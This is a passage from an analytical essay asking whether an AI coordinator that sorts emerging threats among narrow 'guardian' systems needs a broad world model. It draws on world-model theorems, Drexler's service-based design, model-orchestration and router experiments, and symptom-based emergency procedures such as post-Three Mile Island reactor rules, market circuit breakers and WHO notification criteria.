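In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often restarting a hacked irrigation controller fixes it. The observer gives the agent a goal that involves ten restarts, and the agent has to return the controller to its hacked state before each new attempt. The agent achieves the goal if it opens with one action and at most r restarts work, or if it opens with a different action and more than r work. It has to choose its opening action before the first restart, so the choice shows which result it treats as more likely.

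The observer repeats this with increasing values of r. At first the agent bets on more than r successes, and at some point it switches to betting on at most r. If restarts work 30% of the time, the chance of at most two successes in ten is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so an optimal agent switches when r reaches 3. It would switch there only if the true probability was between about 26% and 36%. More restarts would narrow this range, but a less competent agent would widen it because it might switch too early or too late.

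Richens and colleagues also recovered models from the choices of agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

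Theorem 2 concerns agents whose only goal is to be in a certain state right after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices can't be used to bound any transition probability more tightly than between 0 and 1. To choose well, it only has to know which action is most likely to work. It would restart the controller rather than wait if restarting worked 90% of the time and waiting 10%, but also if restarting worked 2% of the time and waiting 1%.

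### Sorters and coordinators

Richens and colleagues do not discuss triage, so we can only infer how their theorems apply to it. A coordinator that only sorts threats succeeds if it names the guardian that an expert would have named. This goal is immediate, as in Theorem 2, so their results do not require the coordinator to have a world model. It could still be very good at its job, just as a hospital switchboard operator can put callers through to the right department without knowing any medicine, because someone who understood the hospital drew up the list. Similarly, the experts who label the coordinator's training examples have already thought about the consequences, but only for the threats they considered.

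A coordinator comes closer to meeting the conditions of Theorem 1 if its designers judge it by how each crisis ends, across many kinds of threat. In the crop failure, it might need to have the network isolated, confirm that the intruder has gone, restore the water before the surviving wheat dies, and then deal with the fungus. This goal is sequential, and a bad first choice could make the later steps impossible. If the coordinator did nearly as well as possible on enough long goals of this kind, its choices would have to encode an accurate model of how crises develop.

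That model might still be quite small. Suppose the coordinator divides the world into 100 situations, such as "malware spreading, source unknown", and has 16 options, one for each combination of guardians it could call, including none. Its world model would consist of 100 × 16 × 100 = 160,000 probabilities, which would fit in a small computer file. The file could include the chance that the cyberattack guardian stops the malware without including anything about how malware works. Such a model covers many domains, as the breadth premise requires, but its knowledge of each is very shallow.

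However, the theorem assumes that each situation is enough to predict what will happen next. "Crops dying and irrigation software behaving oddly" does not meet this condition, because shutting down the network helps if the cause is an intruder and does harm if it is a fungus. The designers could split the situation in two, but then the coordinator would have to find out which of the two it faced. Experts could draw up suitable categories in advance for known threats, but a new threat may behave differently from everything else in its category. Noticing that in time could require the detailed knowledge that the small model leaves out.

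What an agent has to know also depends on how people test it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves results like those of Richens and colleagues for agents that do well on average, rather than on every goal. One result limits how often an agent's memory can confuse two histories that look alike at the moment but call for opposite bets. Suppose the agent's success rate is on average 1% below the best possible, and only bets where the right choice wins at least 75% of the time are counted. If the tests divide equally among four kinds of threat, such confusion can affect at most 12% of cases within each kind. If one kind makes up only 1% of the tests, the formula gives 300% for that kind, which sets no limit. A coordinator could therefore have an excellent average score and know almost nothing about the rarest threats.

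Nayebi also shows that simple bets reveal only whether a probability is above or below 50%. To estimate the probability itself, an observer has to offer the same bet against lotteries with many different odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, a perfect agent's choices would reveal its probabilities to within about 5 percentage points on average (root mean square). A triage coordinator may likewise need a much more precise estimate of the probability if urgency can move the threshold for assigning a case than if the threshold is fixed.

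### When the world changes

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, which no coordinator can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows the agent to choose partly at random. The failure rate must then be below 50%, because an agent with a higher failure rate could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

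The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive. It holds because the goals in the proof have no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state. It needs knowledge only for its opening bet. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, and a coordinator doing triage always has to be quick.

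The extension also depends on defining goals by what actually happens. If success depends only on what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know how the world works. In the extreme case where every state produces the same observation, it needs to know nothing about the transitions between states. Similarly, a coordinator whose designers reward it when the alarms stop may never have to learn whether the crops recovered. It has more reason to learn this if they reward it for the size of the harvest.

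Catastrophes break another assumption, that the agent can get from any state to any other. The proof relies on this each time the agent returns to the hacked controller for another try, but nobody can return the world to how it was before a nuclear war. A simulator that restarts after every disaster would meet the condition. An agent that performed well in it would have to contain an accurate model of the simulator, which might not be an accurate model of the world.

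New threats put the most strain on stationarity, the assumption that transition probabilities never change. Restarting a controller might work 90% of the time until someone writes malware that survives a restart. Conant and Ashby allow for slow change by letting the model change with the system, but this would not help with a sudden surprise. A theorist could keep the probabilities fixed by making "which malware exists" part of the state. But the agent would then have to be competent at goals involving malware that nobody has written yet, and the dispute is over whether any coordinator can be.

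Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent keeps its losses small across a large set of changes to the process that generates its data, it must have learned an approximate model of cause and effect in that process. For an optimal agent, the model must be exact.

Coping with changed conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged world, as Richens and colleagues show by comparing the two theorems. Suppose that dying plants and strange sensor readings always appear together. An agent could plan well without knowing whether the dying plants disturb the sensors or faulty sensors make the system water the plants wrongly. But if engineers replaced the sensors, the agent would need to know which causes which to predict whether the plants would recover.

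This supports the breadth premise better than the good regulator theorem does, since a new threat is a change in conditions. But *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), which studies agents that have only their own experience to go on, points out that the agents in both theorems receive a label identifying the task or the changed conditions. A coordinator facing a new threat gets no such label, and finding out what has changed is a large part of its job. The theorem about changed conditions also deals with changes, such as drier soil or more frequent attacks, to a process whose variables someone has already specified. An undiscovered fungus may not correspond to any variable in the model.

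A coordinator that learns from experience also has evidence only about the choices it has made. If it has always sent strange software behaviour to the cyberattack guardian, it has no record of how the alternatives would have worked. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes models that can predict the effects of actions an agent would not normally take from models that can only predict the results of its usual behaviour. The paper also identifies when a question falls outside the agent's experience. A coordinator that could recognise such questions could at least tell when to escalate a case.

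These theorems don't guarantee that a broad coordinator would succeed. They show that an agent with certain abilities must have a world model, and Richens and colleagues infer from this that where nobody can feasibly learn a good model, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at goals that take many steps. A coordinator would then have to learn some things as it goes, only as fast as evidence arrives. If the wheat fungus is new, even a coordinator that has read every book on agriculture may have to wait for the results of a field trial.

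### Having a model without having goals

Even a coordinator with an accurate model of the whole world would not necessarily have goals of its own. A weather model can predict a flood without having a goal of preventing it. In Richens and colleagues' work, someone else gives the agent every goal, and the agent needs both a goal and a model to plan. They stress that they have proved only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or any other particular purpose.

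However, a good world model makes it much easier to build an agent that can do almost anything. Richens and colleagues note that such a model is enough to find a good policy for any well-defined objective, with no further data or practice. Their method extracts the model from the agent's choices alone, so an outsider who could pose enough test problems to a coordinator might be able to copy its knowledge without seeing its code. People could use the copy to check the coordinator's plans or attach it to a planner that pursues their own goals.

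Designers might also build a broad world model unintentionally. If they trained a coordinator on the final outcomes of many long crises, and it became good enough at handling them, the theorem implies that it would have learned how those crises work. Training it only to match experts' assignments would create less pressure to learn this, but would leave it less prepared for threats the experts had never considered.

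A coordinator's power to act is separate from its ability to predict. A coordinator that can predict what will happen if someone opens a dam can open it only if it has access to the controls, or if people or guardians will follow its orders.

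## Whether a small coordinator can direct more capable systems

Choosing who should do a job often takes much less knowledge than doing it. If that holds for choosing guardians, a coordinator could work with a small, shallow world model and leave the virology and network security to them.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that managers in capable organisations already coordinate specialists without sharing most of their expertise. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little to do with one another from day to day, so people learn and practise them separately. Someone has to manage them all to build and run a chemical plant, but the knowledge this takes overlaps only slightly with that of each field. The manager has to know that the reactor can't start until the engineers have tested the valves, but doesn't have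 to know how the reaction works.

Drexler also cites a translation system in which a managing component sent pieces of each sentence to a few small expert networks, chosen from a pool of thousands. The experts developed specialities in grammar and meaning that nobody had assigned to them. But the managing component was trained alongside the experts on an enormous number of sentences, and there have not been nearly enough catastrophes to train a coordinator for new threats in the same way.

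### Matching threats to guardians by nearness

Drexler proposes a way to match tasks to services. A neural network can turn a description of a task into a vector, a list of numbers that gives the task a position in a space where similar tasks are close together. Each service also has a position in this space and covers the region around it. The system assigns each task to the nearest service. Drexler mentions a search algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor.

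Suppose the space had only two dimensions, one for living things and one for computers. The human disease guardian sits at (1, 0) and the cyberattack guardian at (0, 1). A report of dying wheat and strange irrigation software might sit at (0.6, 0.8). The usual measure of nearness for vectors of length 1 multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results. The report scores 0.6 with the disease guardian and 0.8 with the cyberattack guardian, so the cyberattack guardian gets the case. If the writer forgets to mention the software, the report moves to (1, 0), the same point as the human disease guardian, which isn't allowed to treat wheat.

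Real systems use many more dimensions, and one of them could separate wheat from people. But a service can be close to a task in subject and still be unable to help with it. Drexler suggests training the positions of tasks and services together, so that distance predicts how well a service will perform. That should work where there are plenty of records of past performance, but there won't be for a new kind of threat.

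A task may also land in a gap between tiles. Drexler would then pass it to a slower service that builds new services, and if that failed, to research systems that search even more widely for a solution. In the crop failure, the service-builder might train a plant-disease system, once someone had collected enough samples of the fungus. That might be soon enough for a fungus but not for an intruder, and the coordinator may not yet know which it faces. (Whether a coordinator should have the power to commission new guardians is a separate matter.)

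The service-builder needs to cope with almost any subject, so this design moves the need for breadth out of the coordinator without removing it. Drexler writes that a broad, integrated and extensible set of services would itself *be* general artificial intelligence, but he rejects the assumption that general intelligence has to take the form of a single agent. So his reply to the argument that guardians need a ruler is about where the breadth is located, and it works only if no central component has to gather all of it together.

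### A small model in charge of large ones

In *TRINITY* (December 2025), Xu, Sun and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI put a language model with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in charge of seven larger ones. Three were leading commercial models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The other four were freely available models with around 30 billion parameters each, counting one model twice because it was used both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

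At each turn, the small model reads the question and everything the larger models have written so far. The system uses only the small model's hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents what it has read, and ignores any text it produces. A single layer converts this list into ten scores, seven for choosing a model and three for choosing its role. A "thinker" plans, a "worker" carries out a step, and a "verifier" accepts the answer or sends it back. The process stops when a verifier accepts, or after five turns.

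Xu and colleagues trained 19,456 parameters, 10,240 in that layer and 9,216 that rescale part of the small model. In each generation, they tried about 32 slightly different versions of these parameters, scored each by how often the team's final answer was right, and blended the best into the next generation.

The team averaged 70.4% on new questions from the four benchmarks used in training, which cover mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming. The average was 66.0% when Xu and colleagues kept the three roles but sent every question to GPT-5. But the small model didn't always choose well, and on the reasoning benchmark the coordinated team scored 40.7%, compared with 43.0% for sending everything to Gemini.

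Xu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro coordinate the seven models, with written instructions but no training for the job. It averaged 53.8% in their results table, though their text gives 64.1%. Either way, it did worse than the small coordinator, despite being far more capable. They report that Gemini had trouble keeping track of what each model was good at. The small coordinator had learned this from practice, which suggests that a coordinator gains more from experience with the models it directs than from general capability.

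*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinator with 7 billion parameters, called the Conductor, that directs a similar pool of models. The Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it chooses a model, writes instructions for that model in plain language, and lists which earlier answers the model may see. The researchers trained the Conductor on 960 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a usable plan that led to a wrong answer, and 0 for a plan the software could not read.

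Both coordinators then faced benchmarks that had played no part in their training:

| Unseen benchmark | TRINITY | Best single model in its pool | Conductor | Best single model in its pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.0 | 46.7 | 93.3 | 90.8 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 37.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 76.8 | 75.3 | 87.5 | 84.8 |
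| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 9.6 | 9.4 | not tested | not tested |

The Conductor's scores are higher mainly because its models could write much longer answers. Newer models have since beaten all these scores, and only the comparisons within each experiment matter here. Those comparisons slightly favour coordination. TRINITY's lead on AIME amounts to one problem on a 30-problem exam, and it tied with Claude on BigCodeBench. Xu and colleagues had also searched for the combination of models and training benchmarks in which good choices should reduce errors the most, so their set-up was favourable.

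### Choosing compared with instructing

Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version of the Conductor with 3 billion parameters. By the end of training, the two versions picked the same models equally often, but the larger one scored higher on a programming benchmark. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger version's better-written instructions.

So the larger model's extra ability helped it give instructions, but hardly helped it choose who should carry them out. Triage probably also involves both tasks. Assigning a threat to the cyberattack guardian takes little expertise. Telling that guardian to cut the intruder off but keep the water running on the northern fields, because the wheat there is still alive, takes some knowledge of networks, irrigation and farming. Designers could leave such instructions to the guardians, who know their own work best, but the cyberattack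 guardian would have no reason to think about the wheat. When a threat crosses mandates, someone has to consider the effects outside each guardian's own mandate.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes commercial products based on these two systems. Fugu, which builds on TRINITY, sends each input to one model and assigns no roles. Fugu-Ultra, which builds on the Conductor, writes plans for several models. The pool of models includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fugu-Ultra equalled or beat all three on 8 of 11 benchmarks.

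The simpler Fugu beat all three on seven benchmarks but scored below the best of them on the other four. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests realistic software repairs, it scored 59.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 69.2%. Most of the single-model scores come from the companies that make the models, which may have tested them under different conditions, and this may explain some of the gap. Still, using a coordinator can produce worse results than giving every job to the same capable system, an option that wouldn't exist with narrow guardians.

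### Routers and unfamiliar questions

A router is a program that picks a model for each question. Engineers have built many routers, mostly to save money by sending easy questions to cheap models, and several recent studies evaluate how good the routers' selections are.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five performed almost equally well, and they included one of the simplest, which picks whichever model worked on similar past questions. Even the best set-ups scored 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below a perfect router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. Chance explains only a little of this gap, since about 93% of it remained on one benchmark when the researchers judged each model by the majority of ten attempts.

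Most of the gap between routers and a perfect chooser came from questions that only a few models could answer. On one benchmark, routers fell 51.5 points short on those questions and 4.6 points short on the rest. Lu and colleagues argue that routers learn which models are strong overall but very little about which will succeed on a particular question. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and more thorough training together added only 1.24 points on average.

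*LLMRouterBench* (2026), a larger benchmark covering 21 datasets and 33 models, finds that several recent routers, including widely used commercial ones, do not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores on this benchmark of 68.0 for always using the best single model and 71.9 for the best router. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight would score 73.1, and choosing the best model for each question would score 91.6. These results suggest that routers already get most of the benefit of knowing the type of question, but almost none of the further benefit of knowing which model is best for each question.

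For known classes of threat, a coordinator may need to know only the type. New threats are harder because their type is missing from the records. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, imitated this situation by leaving one family of questions at a time out of a router's training. The router placed questions by meaning, much as Drexler proposes, then chose the model that had done best on the 100 nearest training questions, taking cost into account.

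On the RouterBench benchmark, when every family was present in training, about 95 of those 100 neighbours came from the correct family. When the researchers removed that family from training, about 78 came from a single other family, which was rarely the one whose results would have been the best guide. The router scored 0.6615, while always using the best single model scored 0.6618. In the same way, a report of dying wheat might be grouped with reports of human epidemics because they use similar words.

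When Torti and colleagues replaced the vectors with hidden states from a language model trained to answer questions, the same simple router's score rose to 0.7007. Both kinds of vector came from models with about 7 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the improvement. Part of it seems to come from matching questions that call for the same form of answer, such as multiple choice. But the better vectors mostly helped the router save money. When cost didn't count, none of the routers they tested beat the best single model on unfamiliar families.

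Routers tend to do worse the further new questions are from those they were trained on. *SeLMRoute* (2026) finds that leaving a whole domain, such as mathematics or code, out of training hurts a router's performance more than leaving out one dataset. The losses can be small when the domains are related. In *LLM Router* (2026), six routers trained only on science and engineering questions scored 0.4 to 5.7 points lower on the humanities and social sciences than the same routers trained on a full mixture. *LLM Router* describes its router as intended for related domains and gives no guarantee for radically different ones.

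Some evidence supports the other side. *Router-R1* (2025) describes a router that is itself a language model and reasons between calls, so it can read one model's answer before deciding what to ask next. It outperformed routers that choose only once and generalized well to question sets it had not trained on. Lu and colleagues suspect that further progress may require letting a router see how models begin to tackle a question. In triage, the equivalent would be to ask each guardian for an initial assessment before assigning the case.

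### From benchmarks to guardians

Poor assignments in these experiments often did no harm because nearly all the workers were generalists. On TRINITY's general knowledge benchmark, GPT-5 scored 90.7% and Claude 88.2% when each handled every question alone, so it can't have mattered much which one got a typical question. But a guardian that handles only cyberattacks can do nothing useful about a wheat fungus. With guardians this narrow, almost every case would resemble the questions on which Lu and colleagues' routers did worst, because only one or two guardians could help.

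This comparison may be unfair to narrow guardians, whose differences are much easier to describe than those between GPT-5 and Claude. Even a simple router could avoid sending a missile launch to a virology specialist. Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish the four types of training question from the small model's hidden states. Predicting which model the coordinator had picked was harder, with 71% accuracy. Familiar, clearly labelled threats might be easier to assign than benchmark questions, although mistakes would have worse consequences.

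The workers could also try again. In one of Sakana AI's examples, Claude Opus 4.8 traced a software fault deep into a server's code and reached a dead end. Fugu-Ultra then had GPT-5.5 start over, which found that the fault was in the user's program and the server error was only a symptom. If someone had shut down an irrigation network because of the first diagnosis, the wheat might have died before the second diagnosis corrected it.

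Trying again also depends on being able to recognise a right answer. Sakana AI tested its systems on classical Japanese letters whose writers scattered the characters across the page. There is no established method for recovering the reading order. Fugu-Ultra produced a program that scored 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best single model's program. An expert had already marked the correct order on 25 pages, and a search procedure used those pages to score many attempts and keep the best. A guardian facing an unknown fungus would have no known answers to score its attempts against.

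Unseen benchmarks are also different from unseen kinds of threat. TRINITY was trained on mathematics before it was tested on AIME, and on programming before it was tested on BigCodeBench. In triage terms, these were new instances of known classes. A fairer test would hold back a whole kind of threat and count how often the coordinator reported that no existing handler was responsible for it. TRINITY, the Conductor and Fugu can't give that answer because they have to choose a handler every time.

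Designers could write the mandates out and have the coordinator read them. Some content filters for chatbots already work this way, using a language model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a message breaks it, while others sort messages into a fixed list of categories learned in training. A coordinator with fixed categories would need new training examples whenever a mandate changed. One that read the mandates could notice that the disease guardian's mandate contains the word "human", and could apply a mandate written that morning. It would still have to find out whether the wheat had a disease at all. It would also be less narrow, because applying an unfamiliar rule to an unfamiliar case takes fairly good general understanding, and this is what would make it more adaptable.

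### What has become of narrow services

In 2019 Drexler described AI systems as "notoriously narrow". Separate networks recognised faces, played Go and translated sentences, and he found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. Foundation models, which are trained on very broad data and can be used for many purposes, have made this much easier to imagine. All the workers in the Sakana experiments are foundation models.

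So in those experiments a small generalist chose among large generalists with somewhat different strengths, rather than among specialists. Nielsen and colleagues leave it to future work to add non-language models, such as those for biology or robotics. Until someone tries this, the evidence that a small coordinator could direct narrow guardians is indirect.

Drexler partially answers this by arguing that a bounded task doesn't require bounded knowledge. Knowing a lot about the world may make a translation service better at translating without giving it any other goal. Similarly, a pandemic guardian built on a foundation model could know about missiles and still have a mandate that covers only disease. That seems right, but such a guardian would lose some of the safety that narrowness was meant to provide, because only its training and permissions would keep it away from missiles.

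The small coordinator is a generalist too. TRINITY trained only 20,000 parameters to manage models such as GPT-5, but those parameters adjusted and read out a model that had already learned from a vast range of text. When Xu and colleagues left that model unadjusted and trained only the final layer, the average score fell by 2.6 points, to 67.9%, which suggests that the model already had nearly everything the coordinator needed. None of these experiments tested a coordinator that knew about only one subject, and it's hard to see how such a system could sort questions about all the others.

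On this evidence, the breadth premise seems true in a weak sense. A coordinator needs some knowledge of every domain it sorts, and the easiest way to get that today is to start with a general model. It apparently needs very little depth, at least for familiar kinds of problem. If a model with 0.6 billion parameters really were enough, the coordinator would be unlikely to gain power over anyone by understanding more than they do.

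The coordinator's own understanding matters more when it has to write the instructions, or when the threat is new and the guardians disagree about it. A coordinator that understands little then has to rely on the guardians' reports. TRINITY dealt with this by having one strong model check another's work, which is possible when the models are generalists. But if the cyberattack guardian reports that there is no intruder, a disease guardian can't check the claim, and the coordinator knows too little to tell whether it is wrong.

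## Responding without a diagnosis or a central coordinator

If a coordinator knows too little to judge the guardians' reports, designers could try tying the response to visible harm, so that it begins before anyone knows the cause, or letting the guardians claim threats themselves. Nuclear plants, stock exchanges and health ministries have decades of experience responding to effects.

### Reactors after Three Mile Island

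In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Another instrument showed a high water level in one part of the cooling system. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

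Emergency procedures at the time were event-oriented. Each dealt with a particular accident, so operators had to diagnose the accident before they could find the right instructions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to write procedures that start from symptoms, such as falling pressure, or from safety functions, the few conditions that keep a reactor safe whatever has gone wrong. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, operators check six safety functions in a fixed order, beginning with whether the nuclear chain reaction has stopped and whether the core is cool enough. With these procedures, operators at Three Mile Island would have added water because the core was overheating, even without knowing about the valve.

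Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, report that all Western countries with significant nuclear programmes came to see the benefits of basing emergency procedures on symptoms. At the Point Lepreau plant in Canada, operators who recognise the cause of an upset follow the procedure for that cause, if there is one. Another set of procedures applies when critical safety parameters go outside their limits. A system of guardians could work similarly, with each guardian handling the threats it recognises and a general emergency procedure covering the rest.

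Responding without a diagnosis is attractive for orphan threats because nobody has to foresee them. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, owners of boiling-water reactors wrote procedures for responding to whatever the instruments show, not just to accidents that risk analysts had postulated. The procedures therefore also cover sequences of events that the analysts consider extremely improbable.

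However, *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a review of the approaches that followed Three Mile Island, raises the concern that diverse accidents can share symptoms. If those accidents need different treatment, a procedure based on symptoms could be wrong for one of them. A reactor is also a much easier case than the world. Physicists know what keeps nuclear fuel safe, so engineers can write a short list of safety functions and be fairly sure it is complete. A similar list for civilisation might include food, water, electricity and public health, but nobody could be confident it was complete.

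### Halting the market

American stock exchanges stop trading when the S&P 500 share index falls far enough below its previous close, whatever the reason. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends it for the day. Exchange representatives and advisers from large trading firms reviewed these "circuit breakers" in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021). They studied four halts in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, all of them at the 7% threshold:

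| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The program behind these halts received a new value of the index every second and compared it with a threshold. It had no information about the virus or the collapse in oil prices that helped cause the fall on 9 March.

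The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm. Prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, although the index fell further at some point after every halt. This evidence is fairly weak, because nobody knows what would have happened on those days without a halt, and the reviewers were assessing rules that their own industry runs. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* also has the second weakness, because it is an announcement by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association.

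A halt also does nothing about the cause. The circuit breaker gave traders 15 minutes to think, while general-purpose institutions tried to address the cause. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero and set up a lending facility, and the government promised a stimulus plan.

### Four questions about an unknown disease

Health officials use a method that asks for a little more judgment. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, each government has an office that reports possible international emergencies to the World Health Organization, or WHO. Annex 2 of the regulations lists four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, that the office must always report. For an event of unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

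- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, countries must notify WHO of an event if they answer yes to any two of the assessment questions. An unknown agent is one of the listed reasons to consider an event unusual, so not knowing the cause already counts as one yes. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 kept this rule, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The amended annex also names clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause.

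*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011) reported how offices in 142 states judged ten fictional events. A panel of seven experts thought five of the events required notification, and a median of 82% of the offices agreed. For the four events the panel would not have reported, the median agreement was only 51%. The panel could not agree about the remaining event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people, though 78% of the offices would have reported it. Like the wheat fungus, foot-and-mouth disease affects farm products, and it was unclear whether the regulations covered it.

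About 64% of the offices also broke the rule at least once, mostly by deciding against notification after answering yes to two questions. If the typical office had followed the rule strictly, it would have dismissed only one of the four unnecessary cases instead of two, and it would not have been significantly better at catching the important ones. Personal judgment seems to have improved on the rule in this test, though four cases are not many.

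Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the rule on a much larger sample. An investigator applied it strictly to 175 past disease events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then decided with hindsight that 46 of the events had been of international concern. The rule had flagged 44 of these, but also 80 of the other 129. The investigator's answers matched the experts' in 96% of cases on travel and trade restrictions, but in only 50% on seriousness.

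So nearly two out of three alarms were false. Edelstein and colleagues consider this acceptable while there are few notifications, since missing a serious event would be much worse. A notification also disrupts much less than closing a port or disconnecting a power station. If guardians used similar questions to trigger drastic action, the false alarms could do more damage than the threats.

Annex 2 also determines only whether WHO hears about an event. WHO's staff must still assess it, and *Global public health intelligence* describes how they repeat their initial assessment whenever new information arrives. An unknown cause is one reason they begin a more detailed assessment. The four questions therefore work much like the reject option, passing an unfamiliar case to people who can study it.

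### Limiting what an attacker could do

Drexler proposes a way to prepare for attacks without predicting which one will come. Before any crisis, AI systems would compete in simulations, with some designing attacks and others designing defences. The simulations would be biased in the attackers' favour, and the defenders would have far greater resources. Governments or other institutions would then build the defences with ample spare capacity.

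Once the defences were in place, surveillance would give an upper limit on what each potentially hostile group could physically do. For example, a laboratory with one small fermenter can produce only a limited amount of any pathogen, including one nobody has thought of. Security services could act if a group's equipment might let it do more than the defences could stop. They would not need to know the group's plans or classify them as biological attacks or cyberattacks.

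This plan could cover many orphan threats, but only those that come from people or machines with resources that others can monitor. It would not cover a natural fungus, for example, which has no equipment to limit. Crude versions of the plan might also require harsh restrictions on everyone's physical resources, though Drexler expects better designs to need milder ones.

The design contest would also require an enormous breadth of knowledge, because Drexler wants it to approximate a world in which engineers have already worked out every feasible technology. That knowledge would be used for preparation, and the services that supplied it would not have to command anyone. But somebody would have to decide which capabilities were too dangerous and update the limits as new methods made small laboratories more powerful. Drexler acknowledges that his short analysis raises more questions than he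 can explore in it, including what laws and political order such a system would need.

### Letting guardians claim threats

Reid Smith's Contract Net protocol (1980) is an early method for sharing out work among computers without a permanent dispatcher. A computer with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager and broadcasts a description of it, along with the eligibility requirements, what a bid should contain and a deadline. The other computers compare the task with their own abilities and may bid. The manager awards the contract to the best bidder, which can divide the task and announce the pieces in the same way.

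In the crop failure, whichever guardian first noticed the trouble could announce it and act as manager, without knowing beforehand what the others could do. The cyberattack guardian might bid to investigate the irrigation software, and the others might decline. If nobody bid, Smith's protocol would let the manager request immediate replies showing whether each computer was busy, ineligible or uninterested. If every guardian replied "ineligible", the manager could identify an orphan threat, even if no guardian knew what the threat was.

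But Smith designed the protocol for computers that cooperate and assess their own abilities fairly well. Suppose the threat is an orphan and each of five guardians has a 20% chance of dealing with it. If each guardian's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 40%, the highest of the five will average about 33%. Choosing the highest bid favours whichever guardian overestimates itself most. Designers could reject bids below some minimum, but they would have to choose the minimum, and it would help only if similar bids meant roughly the same thing from every guardian.

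Overlapping mandates are simpler because several guardians may respond to the same threat without first having to win a contract. If five guardians each independently catch 30% of new threats, the chance that all five miss a threat is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. It would take 13 such guardians to reduce this to 1%.

Guardians trained on similar data, or built from the same foundation model, would probably miss many of the same threats. Suppose all five are unable to detect 40% of new threats, and each catches half of the rest. Each guardian still catches 30% overall, but about 42% of threats now get past all five, and adding more guardians of the same kind could not bring this below 40%.

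| Relation between the guardians | Nobody catches the threat | Exactly one does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| Shared blind spot covering 40% of threats | 42% | 9% | 49% |
| Identical | 70% | 0% | 30% |

Overlap also makes coordination more important in one respect, because guardians that respond to the same threat might interfere with each other. In the independent case, two or more would respond to nearly half of all new threats. Having more guardians also produces more false alarms. If each guardian mistakes 2% of harmless events for threats, five independent guardians will raise at least one false alarm for about 10% of such events.

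### The crop failure again

Responding to effects works quite well when staple crops start to die. A rule could release grain reserves once the expected harvest falls below a certain level. If the irrigation controllers behave strangely, another rule could disconnect them from outside networks while farm workers run the pumps by hand. Disconnecting them would cut off any intruder, and pumping by hand would keep the surviving wheat alive if the cause is a fungus.

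In the earlier example, where a fungus was 70% likely and an intruder 30%, the better of the two options had an expected harm of 45. Suppose running the pumps by hand and treating the plants does 35 units of harm if there is a fungus and 25 if there is an intruder. The expected harm is then 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 25 = 32.

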